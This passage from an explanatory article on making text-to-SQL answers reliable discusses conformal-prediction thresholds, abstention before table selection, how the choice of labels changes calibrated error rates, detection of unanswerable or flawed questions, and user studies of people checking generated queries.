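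Every check passes because the table exists, there is no join to test, and the 2 in the reply matches the 2 in the result. If all five samples use the location column, the obvious choice, then A is 1 and the gate shows the answer without a warning.

Something similar happened in a trial with a government organisation's records of hazardous materials. The system was asked how many pounds of water the organisation used per year. It answered 230,158 for 2022, based on storage reports that give the weight of products containing water, and it made the same choice in repeated runs. An expert at the organisation then explained that usage means the weight of the chemical itself in the products the organisation hands out. With that definition, the system calculated about 2,619 pounds for the 2024 fiscal year. The two figures cover different periods, and nobody has checked the second against an independent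 total, so they don't show how large the error was.

Venkat and Anjali propose turning such definitions into checks. A rule against using the storage reports to answer questions about usage would reject the water answer, however many samples agreed on it. In the shop example, a rule requiring a condition on `status` in every revenue query would reject the query that returns 350. They haven't tested the idea yet, and someone would still have to write the rules.

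### A threshold with a guarantee

The thresholds in that gate are plausible numbers that come with no promise about the error rate. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing a threshold that does. Suppose a classifier looks at a piece of model output and gives a probability to each of two labels, "fine" and "mistake". To limit how often the true label gets lost to 10%:

1. Take 99 past outputs whose true labels someone has checked.
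2. For each, calculate a strangeness score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label.
3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th as the cut-off.
4. For a new output, keep every label whose strangeness is no higher than the cut-off. This may leave one label, both or neither.

The guarantee holds for any classifier. If the new output comes from the same source as the other 99, its true label's strangeness score is equally likely to land at any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In general, with n checked examples and an accepted error level α, the cut-off is the score at place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With a poor classifier, however, both labels often remain, which doesn't help in deciding.

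The guarantee holds only if the old and new examples come from the same source. Formally, they must be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. A company that calibrates on its analysts' questions and then opens the tool to the sales team no longer meets this condition. The guarantee is also an average, so a system could be right 99% of the time on easy questions and much less often on hard ones and still meet a 90% target.

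### Stopping at the choice of tables

*Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this method before the system writes any SQL. A small language model trained for the task lists the tables and columns that a question needs, one token at a time. The researchers call the first token that differs from the correct list a branching point. In the shop example, the model might end the list after `country`, `amount` and `order_date`. That ending is the branching point, because `status` should have come next.

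The model's probabilities don't help detect these branching points, because they were close to 1 whether the token was right or wrong, which is common in models after this kind of training. Chen and colleagues therefore trained small classifiers on the activity in the model's inner layers and used conformal prediction to turn each classifier's output into a set of labels. The five best classifiers vote on which labels to keep, and the system stops if "branching point" is one of them.

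Each classifier loses the true label at most 10% of the time. The vote loses it only if at least half of the classifiers lose it at once. If the average share of classifiers that lose it is at most α, the chance that this share reaches one half is at most α divided by one half, or 2α. So the vote keeps the true label at least 80% of the time, even if the classifiers make the same mistakes.

That is a promise about an average token. Since nearly all tokens are fine, it doesn't strictly guarantee that the system detects 80% of the branching points, which is what a user would care about. In the experiments, detection did stay above the promised level. On BIRD the results were:

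| | Tables | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| List exactly right if the system never stops | 79.7% | 75.3% |
| Questions on which it stops | 31.9% | 35.5% |
| Stops on a question it would have got right | 12.8% | 13.5% |
| List exactly right when it doesn't stop | 98.9% | 97.4% |

The third row gives shares of all questions, so about four in ten stops were unnecessary. When the system stops, it can ask the user whether a particular table is relevant and then continue. With correct replies, its table lists were exactly right for 96.9% of the questions, and the final queries from a small SQL model were 64.7% accurate, compared with 55.8% for the best earlier method with the same model.

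Even with a perfect list of tables and columns, that model would have got only 66.2% of its queries right. The guarantee doesn't cover a query that writes 'Germany' for 'DE', because the column is right. The method also needs access to a model's inner layers, which companies that sell models through an online service don't normally give.

### A promise about which labels?

One can also calibrate the complete answer. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, studied a simple system of this kind. It generates 50 queries per question, answers with the most common result, and uses that result's share of the queries as its score. The threshold comes from n questions with known answers. The system takes the lowest threshold at which

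(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where k is the number of those questions it would answer wrongly. With 254 questions and α at 10%, it can afford 24 wrong answers.

The guarantee is that at most 10% of all new questions will get a wrong answer, and withheld answers don't count as wrong. This is weaker than a selective risk of 10%, which would mean that 10% of the answers given were wrong. A system that answered only half of the questions could meet the guarantee even if 20% of its answers were wrong.

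To check the promise, Liu and colleagues used 508 reworded Spider questions and changed only the definition of "wrong". One set of labels came from comparing results on the benchmark's single database, which is normal practice. Another required agreement with the reference query on every database in a larger test suite. For two of their models, two SQL experts also judged the 1,028 different answers, without seeing the reference queries or the other labels. The systems were calibrated in the normal way, with a limit of 10%:

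| Who decides what is wrong | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's single database | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Test suite | 13.0% | 20.3% |
| Two experts | 20.0% | 17.2% |

Both systems stayed within their promised limit on wrong answers according to the labels they were calibrated on, but by the experts' judgement, users would have received wrong answers nearly twice as often. The error rate measured by the stricter test suite was too low for one model and too high for the other. The experts judged only about 37% of the answers it rejected to be wrong, along with 15% to 18% of those it accepted. Many of the rejected answers were better than the reference. For example, one reference query for a student's phone number returned nothing because it searched for "timmothy" in lower case, while the database has "Timmothy". The model's query found the number.

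The choice of labels also affects how useful agreement looks. For XiYan-32B, grouping the queries by their results on the whole test suite, instead of on one database, seemed to raise the AUROC of agreement by 8.3 points when the same suite supplied the labels. With the experts' labels, the gain was 1.5 points, which could be chance. For Kwai-32B, the gain was 9.2 points with the suite's labels and 7.0 with the experts'.

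The expert figures cover two models on one benchmark, and some answers kept the test suite's label because the experts thought the question too vague to judge. Liu and colleagues tried nine ways of handling such cases, and under each one the true risk was still 6 to 12 points above the reported risk. A company that wants a real 10% limit would need to calibrate on its own questions, with answers that its own experts have checked.

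### Questions the database cannot answer

Some questions have no correct query. The shop's database holds no costs, for example, so no query can calculate its profit from German customers. A model asked for that profit may well return revenue instead, and all five samples may do the same. Such questions are not rare. *Query Carefully* (Saxer, Aigner and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of a commercial product in which 20% of the questions users typed were ambiguous or otherwise problematic.

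Saxer and colleagues wrote 80 unanswerable questions about a cancer database, ten in each of eight categories, and gave them to Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Given rules for when to reply "unanswerable question", the model identified little more than a third of them. Adding examples of similar answerable and unanswerable questions raised this to nearly 80% without reducing accuracy on ordinary questions. The unanswerable examples came from the same set of 80, so the model saw questions much like each test question, and a new system would probably identify fewer.

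Detection was almost perfect for questions that no SQL query could answer and for questions about columns that don't exist. It was 50% for questions about missing values, such as which genes are active in "Martian cancer tissues", since a schema doesn't show which values are missing. An empty list is arguably the right answer to that question. Detection was lowest, at 30%, for questions that could refer to more than one column. When asked for "the score" of a gene, the model used one of several score columns and didn't mention the others.

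Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PremiseSQL*, ran a much larger test with newer models. They made 1,800 flawed questions by altering sound ones from Spider and BIRD, and gave both versions to 16 models under three sets of instructions:

| What the instructions say | Flaws recognised | Sound questions that got a query |
|---|---|---|
| Write SQL for this question | 31.9% | 98.8% |
| The question may contain errors | 67.2% | 90.3% |
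| The question contains a flaw | 93.1% | 52.3% |

With ordinary instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, recognised only 49.2% of the flaws. The bottom row partly measures whether models follow an instruction even when it is false, as it is for every sound question. Qwen3.5-397B almost always followed it, writing a query for only 0.4% of the sound questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro still wrote one for 94.1%.

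The middle row is the realistic option. If 20 of every 100 questions were flawed, models would on average recognise about 13 of them and turn away about 8 of the 80 sound ones. With no warning in the instructions, they would recognise 6 flawed questions and turn away 1 sound one. Which is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

Even with that warning, the models were worst at noticing the flaws that matter most here. They recognised 97% of self-contradictory questions but only 24% of ambiguous ones and 19% of those with an unclear purpose. Lin and colleagues also examined 8,000 failures and found that in 73% the model had silently filled the gap with its own assumption. For example, when asked about a "person with id 5" in a film database, a model may assume that the person is an actor. The flaws are artificial, so those in real users' questions may be easier or harder to catch,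 but a model makes the same kind of silent assumption when it calculates "revenue" as a sum over all orders.

### What people notice

A warning is only useful if the reader can do something with it. In the user experiment by Ning and colleagues, 26 people with varying knowledge of SQL spent 45 minutes each correcting queries that older text-to-SQL systems had got wrong. They worked with four kinds of support:

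| Support | Queries repaired correctly | Average time for a correct repair |
|---|---|---|
| None, editing the SQL directly | 55% | 110 seconds |
| Step-by-step explanation in English | 56% | 111 seconds |
| Diagram of the query | 60% | 116 seconds |
| Chatbot that asks about the query | 53% | 129 seconds |

The differences could easily be due to chance. Half of the 26 participants ranked the step-by-step explanation most useful, and 16 ranked the chatbot last. Difficulty mattered far more than the tool, as participants repaired 73% of the easy queries and 30% of the hard ones. Every query in the experiment was wrong, so it measured how well people fix a known error, and someone who doesn't suspect an error is worse off.

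Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, tested conditions closer to ordinary use. They gave 12 BIRD questions to 20 people who knew SQL. Half used a commercial product built on GPT-4o that showed them its query to check and edit, and the other half wrote their own SQL. The product's users were 31% faster but got 46% of the answers right, compared with 64% for those who wrote SQL. With so few people, the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and it shrinks to 14 points without one participant for whom the product kept timing out.

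Of the 65 wrong answers from the product's users, 34 came from queries that ran normally and returned a believable result. When asked how many authors are named Adam, four of the ten users submitted a query that looked for "Adam" anywhere in the name, which also counted Douglas Adams, and got 39 instead of 21. These users could read SQL and had the query on the screen. Participants' positive remarks while working didn't reliably go with correct answers.

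People do better with a narrower task. When the system built by Chen and colleagues asked ten students with no SQL experience whether a given table or column was relevant, their answers produced an exactly correct column list for 93.3% of the questions. Students who knew SQL reached 95.8%. Better displays can also help. Ipeirotis and Zheng describe a 30-person study in which users of SQLucid, which links an English explanation to the matching parts of the query, completed 85% of the tasks correctly, compared with 56% and 67% with two older tools.

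In all of these studies, people saw the query, the tables or at least some column names. The intended user of these products may see only a sentence such as "Revenue from German customers in 2025 was 350 euros". None of the studies measured how often such users doubt a wrong answer, or whether a warning next to it changes what they do. An experiment could give people a mixture of right and wrong answers, some with warnings, and record which figures they would put in a report.

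The Spider results show why the warnings need such a test. The new rule flagged 154 answers, of which 138 were correct. A reader who checked every flagged answer would recheck almost nine correct answers for each wrong one, and might soon stop checking. Readers could understand a specific note, such as "this total includes a cancelled order", without knowing SQL, but a system can write one only if it has information that cancelled orders matter.
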